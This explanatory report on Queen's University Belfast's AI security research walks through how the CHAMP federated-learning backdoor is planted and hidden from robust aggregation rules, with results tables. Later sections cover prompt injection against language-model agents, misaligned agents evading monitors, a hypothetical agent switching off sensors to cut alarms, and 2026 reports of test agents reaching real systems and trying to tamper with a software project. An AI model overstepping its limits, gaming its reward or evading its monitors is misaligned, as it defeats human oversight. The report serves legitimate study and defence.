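The *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists a March 2025 conference paper on this weakness, *A wolf in sheep's clothing*. Its subject is in-distribution attacks, which use updates that fall within the normal spread of honest updates. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) gives a full account of one such attack, called CHAMP, which comes from a doctoral project funded by the Cyber-AI Hub. The details and figures below are for CHAMP.

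To plant a backdoor, the malicious client stamps a white square, three pixels by three, in the corner of all its pictures of one class and labels them as another class. If the backdoor gets into the shared model, the model works normally except on pictures with the square.

Training on these pictures alone produces an unusual update, so the client minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_pois + α × L_prox

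L_pois is small when the backdoor works. L_prox is small when the client's model stays close to the latest shared model, which helps hide the attack from the server. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The server rejects the update if L_prox counts for too little, and the backdoor disappears if it counts for too much.

The attacker does not know which rule the server uses, but can work out whether the last attempt succeeded, because the server has to send every client the new shared model. In each round, the malicious client trains six small models, three with different amounts of poison and three without. It then trains a simple classifier on their outputs for stamped pictures to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The client applies this classifier to the shared model and gets a score v between 0 and 1. This is a form of membership inference in which the attacker looks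 for its own data.

The client sets α to one minus the average of v over the last few rounds. If the average is 0, the server has apparently been rejecting the poison, so α is 1 and camouflage gets full weight. If the average is 0.8, α falls to 0.2 and the client attacks harder. The classifier can detect smaller shifts in the outputs than a simpler count of how many stamped pictures the shared model gets wrong, which stays near zero until the backdoor is fairly strong.

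McGaughey and colleagues tested CHAMP with ten clients, one of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Across nine aggregation rules, CHAMP raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47 percentage points over an ordinary backdoor. The table shows the percentage of stamped pictures that the final model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Bulyan combines Multi-Krum with a trimmed mean, and AlignIns compares the directions of the updates.

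| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary backdoor | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 99.2 | not tested | 50.6 | not tested |
| Median | 24.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4 | 26.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 |
| Krum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 3.1 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 83.0 |
| Bulyan | 0 | 96.1 | 0.8 | 82.1 |
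| AlignIns | 0.2 | 98.4 | 2.5 | 33.6 |

The rules that stopped the ordinary backdoor best did worst against CHAMP. Krum, the clearest case, adopts one client's model outright, so a malicious client that passes as the most typical one replaces the shared model with its own. Under plain averaging, that client would have had a tenth of the weight. The median and trimmed mean never give one client as much influence as Krum does, and they held CHAMP to between 20% and 37%, although they were less effective against the ordinary backdoor.

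The headline results favour the attacker because they use whichever of three distance measures worked best against each rule, a choice that an attacker who does not know the rule cannot make. With the Huber loss throughout, which the team recommends when the rule is unknown, the attack's average success rate on CIFAR-10 is 56%, compared with 62% when the best measure is chosen for each rule and 18% for the ordinary backdoor.

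Every client also took part in every round, and all had similar data. This setup could describe ten hospitals training a model together, but a phone maker with millions of devices might use only a small sample in each round. A single malicious phone would then rarely get a turn or any useful feedback. A careful operator might also notice the attack in some cases, because with Krum on Fashion-MNIST, the model's accuracy on normal pictures was 81.7% under CHAMP, compared with 88.2% under the ordinary backdoor.

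Other teams have found the same weakness. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, also describes poisoning the model with updates that stay within the server's trusted region. Guo, Wang and colleagues, including one at Queen's, argue in *Poisoning with A Pill* that statistical filters don't account for redundancy, meaning that some parts of a network matter much more than others.

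No ready fix exists yet. McGaughey and colleagues leave a new aggregation rule to future work and suggest that the server could adapt their test for backdoors, though it would have to do so without knowing what the trigger looks like. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) finds that most existing rules judge updates either by distance or by behaviour, such as the error rate. Checking behaviour on clean pictures would probably miss a backdoor too, since the model still gets those pictures right. The same paper concludes that some risk of manipulation always remains, which may be acceptable in advertising but not in health care or self-driving cars. For those uses, controlling who can join the training probably matters more than which rule the server applies.

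### Membership inference

Another Belfast paper presents QL-PGD, which protects the privacy of training data by defending against membership inference. DSIT lists it as a July 2025 article in the *Journal of Information Security and Applications*, and its title describes the defence as efficient. Efficiency matters because the established defences have drawbacks. *MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2022) lists these defences as strong regularisation (penalising a model for fitting its training data too closely), training a second model on the first one's outputs, hiding confidence scores, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training and can make the model less accurate. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for two defences on a standard image classifier. One attack guessed membership correctly 55.6% of the time against 15%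 dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Strict differential privacy cut this to 50.3%, close to the 50% expected from chance. These average figures leave almost no room for better privacy, so a defence such as QL-PGD would have to improve on existing ones by preserving more accuracy, using less computing time, or protecting the few people whose records are much easier to identify than the average.

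## From attack research to AI assurance and AI safety

CSIT's researchers have tested most of their attacks and defences on public datasets or small test networks, not on systems in daily use. Some of them found that this was the norm when they reviewed the field for the UK government. For that review, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, including Alouani and Miller, analysed 415 of about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023. Of the academic papers on attacks, 60% presented white-box attacks and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. The team found no evaluation "in the wild" and no evidence that anyone had deployed the defences academics had proposed.

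They predicted that most existing defences would do worse once millions of people used the models, and they called for trials on industrial testbeds and testing by red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). They also judged defences with a mathematical proof to be impractical for now, because training takes several orders of magnitude longer, even for small models.

The review used only public sources, so it would have missed defences that companies keep secret. The centre's later papers address part of the review's criticism. GWAD defends against attackers who can only send queries, and CHAMP's attacker does not know which rule the server uses. But both teams still tested on public image datasets such as CIFAR-10.

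### The Cyber-AI Hub

The Cyber-AI Hub is the centre's main way of working with companies. It runs from 2023 to 2027, with £10.4 million of public money and £4.5 million from partners, and has four strands. The Technologies Hub pairs Queen's researchers with companies that have a base in Northern Ireland. A doctoral programme pays 15 students £27,000 a year each, and 40 bursaries support master's students. The fourth strand is an annual survey of Northern Ireland's cyber security industry.

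The consultancy Steer Economic Development evaluated the programme for DSIT, which published the results in March 2026. Five company projects were active, against a target of eight. Four of the original eight companies had left. Skurio went into administration, another company bought Ampliphae's team and technology, Nvidia's project lead was leaving the firm, and Cynalytica had never fully engaged. Problems with state subsidy rules had also delayed the projects by seven to eight months. Pytilia, a Belfast software company, began work in November 2023 but did not get a signed contract until August 2024, which made it hard to share code with the university.

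Of the 15 doctoral students, 13 remained, so the programme will miss its target of 15 graduates.

The evaluators concluded that it was too early to measure the programme's impact. They found no measurable job creation from the company projects, which are supposed to account for 150 jobs. The best commercial evidence comes from Rapid7, a US security company with 500 staff in Belfast, which says its partnership with Queen's helped it win a multimillion-pound customer. But the evaluators studied only two projects closely, and both companies had stayed in the programme. They planned to wait a year before interviewing companies that had left.

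Most of the projects apply AI to security. Rapid7's current project ranks security alerts by urgency, Pytilia's ranks software flaws by the danger they pose to a particular company, and Controlsoft's looks for intruders in industrial control systems. DSIT lists 27 publications from the doctoral students' work. Judging by their titles, only about six concern attacks on AI or on the data it relies on. Others deal with encryption chips, phone antennas and sediment in the Mekong.

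### STEADY and the Ampliphae project

Two of the nine company projects that DSIT lists set out to secure AI itself. One was STEADY ("Secure & Trustworthy Ensemble AI systems for real-world DeploYment"), a project with the defence and aerospace company Thales. According to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub programme* (2025), it originally aimed to provide tools for verifying that machine learning models are robust.

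An ensemble combines the answers of several models, which helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated. A majority vote fails only when at least two of them miss the same attack, so it misses

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. An attacker can undo this gain, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others trained on similar data. If the same disguise beats all three detectors, the vote fails as well. Good results on ordinary data therefore do not verify an ensemble against an attacker.

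By the time of the 2026 evaluation, the STEADY team had finished its work on detecting anomalous data. A model's test score applies only to inputs that resemble the test data, so a deployed system needs a way to notice unfamiliar inputs, perhaps so that it can pass the decision to a person. The team had then started using a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which safety engineers at the University of York developed. The method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a trained component is safe enough for a particular use.

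A safety case has to cover accidents as well as attacks, so STEADY is broader than most of the centre's research on AI security. Safety cases also suit systems that nobody can test completely. For *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviewed the technical director for security of AI research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security. She argued for designing systems to be secure from the start, because testing them against every AI-driven eventuality is impossible. STEADY's proof of concept was still unfinished, so it remains unclear whether its methods work on a real Thales system.

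The Ampliphae project was about the security of AI in open 5G networks, where false measurements can mislead an xApp. The team built an application for network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones. They built it to test the security of machine learning, but then realised that a telecoms operator might want the application itself. The encryption company Arqit acquired Ampliphae's technology and innovation team in May 2025, and the project closed. The Hub has since discussed the application's commercial potential with BT.

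DSIT lists the application as the project's output and does not report any security tests of it. Some of the research has continued in the doctoral programme. In August 2025, students published an article on detecting poisoned phone measurements, and that October students presented work on defending AI-enabled radio networks.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The centre works on national security through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership. A minister announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). In March 2026, DSIT gave the same figure for LASR's public funding.

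The government's founding partners in LASR were Queen's, the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science) and Plexal, a company that runs the work with industry. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists LASR among the bodies it works with on AI and cyber risks.

LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the laboratory's purpose as addressing threats "to and from AI". It calls CSIT the "Cyber-AI nexus", where companies and academics will develop and demonstrate "AI-based security technologies". Read literally, CSIT's role is to use AI for security, as most of the Hub's projects do, though its researchers have also published on threats to AI. The description does not mention a specific Belfast research project.

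One person interviewed for DSIT's 2026 evaluation called the thinking behind the Hub "pioneering and influential" in shaping LASR. The evaluation's later summaries present this influence on LASR's design as fact. This overstates the evidence because the evaluation does not identify the speaker, and the interviewees included several CSIT staff as well as LASR's strategy lead at the Foreign Office. Some influence is still plausible, since the Hub began before LASR and Queen's belongs to both.

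LASR may matter more to the centre after March 2027, when the Hub's funding ends. DSIT had no plan to continue that funding, and one interviewee suggested LASR as a possible way to get new funding.

### When the system acts

A person may still catch a detector's wrong label, but an agent, a system that acts by itself, can do damage before anyone checks its decisions. For example, if an agent blocked every flow that the retrained LUCID flagged, each false alarm would cut off a harmless connection.

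Students on the Hub's doctoral programme have worked on agents of this kind. A July 2024 conference paper applied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, to intrusion response on an aircraft. An October 2025 paper, *Evaluation of autonomous intrusion response agents in adversarial and normal scenarios*, examined how such agents perform with and without an attack. A fair test needs both conditions, because an agent that disconnects every suspicious machine may appear to perform very well during an attack but be useless in normal operation.

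Such an agent can also fail in two different ways. If an intruder sends traffic that makes a hospital's healthy database server look infected, and the agent disconnects the server, that is a failure of adversarial robustness, because someone chose the input to cause the mistake. If the designers rewarded the agent for reducing the number of alarms, and it learned to switch off the sensors, that is a failure of alignment, which concerns what a system pursues when nobody is interfering with it. Making the agent robust to hostile traffic would not prevent this second failure, because hostile traffic did not cause it.

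The definition of an adversarial example shows the same difference, because it assumes that somebody knows the correct answer and has trained the model to give it. Alignment research examines whether the training taught the model the right aim.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, likewise distinguishes between AI systems misbehaving without an adversary and attackers building inputs to get a result they want. In their review for the government, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues counted a problem as AI security only if it involved malicious intent and a willing attacker, and they excluded safety, reliability and bias. By that definition, nearly all the Belfast work on attacks and defences is security research.

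### Where security and alignment meet

The distinction is harder to maintain for agents built on language models. These agents receive instructions as text, and they also read web pages, emails and files as text. An attacker can therefore write a web page that includes an instruction to send the user's files to a certain address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has carried out an evasion attack using only a persuasive sentence, without needing a gradient or having to limit the size of the change to the input.

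Developers can respond by training the model to act only on its user's instructions, which is partly a matter of alignment, or by restricting what the agent can do, which is ordinary security. An agent with no permission to send files cannot leak them even if the sentence fools it. But an agent that is allowed to do very little is not very useful.

Some of the Hub's projects could face this problem. A model that ranks security alerts reads data that an intruder has partly written, so the intruder has a reason to make a serious alert look unimportant. Pytilia's system collects reports of software flaws from outside sources and will answer questions in ordinary language. If a language model reads those reports, anyone who can edit one of the sources may be able to influence the answers.

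The two fields also overlap when the model is the adversary. Developers can use a second model to monitor an agent for bad behaviour. That monitor is a classifier, so a misaligned agent that tried to avoid detection would be carrying out an evasion attack. The agent might know far more about the monitor than Hydra's attacker knew about Neptune. Testing a monitor only against the behaviour its designers thought of would repeat the main weakness in GADoT's evaluation, the lack of an adaptive attack.

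Backdoors raise a similar difficulty, because a tester who does not know about CHAMP's white square will probably approve a poisoned model. Someone checking an agent for hidden aims also has to find the circumstances that bring them out. But the Belfast experiments used small image classifiers with a fixed trigger, so they are not evidence of how often language models acquire hidden aims or how hard those aims would be to find.

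### Demands on both fields since the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to tamper with an open-source software project that others rely on. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

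More robust classifiers would have done little to prevent such incidents, which resulted from what the agents did and what their surroundings let them do. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October with 420 signatories, says the companies' security failures can be read as evidence that alignment matters or as lapses in standard security practice that a stronger sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) would have prevented. The signatories want work on both alignment and security practice. They include Battista Biggio, whose group did some of the earliest work on adversarial examples, and Giovanni Apruzzese, who judged Hydra's scenario realistic in a review.

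The letter links the two fields through the principle that how much a sandbox allows a model to do should depend on how well people can predict the model's behaviour. Because people currently predict it poorly, the signatories want developers to start by keeping models with hacking abilities off the internet entirely.

That rule is reasonable for testing, but it is not enough for agents whose job is to use the internet. The letter therefore also asks for an international body to set standards for alignment and for less drastic forms of containment. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. These reports would supply some of the evidence from real use that Martinez del Rincon and colleagues could not find.

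The NCSC has made similar demands. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, which sets out questions it wants researchers to work on. Two of its staff introduced the chapter by arguing that the newest models are changing what attackers and defenders can do.

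The NCSC has also published a paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, that divides attacks on AI systems into seven classes. It finds that many weaknesses specific to machine learning need dedicated defences that are not yet mature or widely used. Much of the Belfast research fits these classes. Hydra's altered packets and Alouani's patches are forms of "model input manipulation", and CHAMP's stamped pictures are a form of "training data poisoning". But all seven classes require a malicious actor, so they do not cover a model that breaks into a real system during a test when nobody has attacked it.
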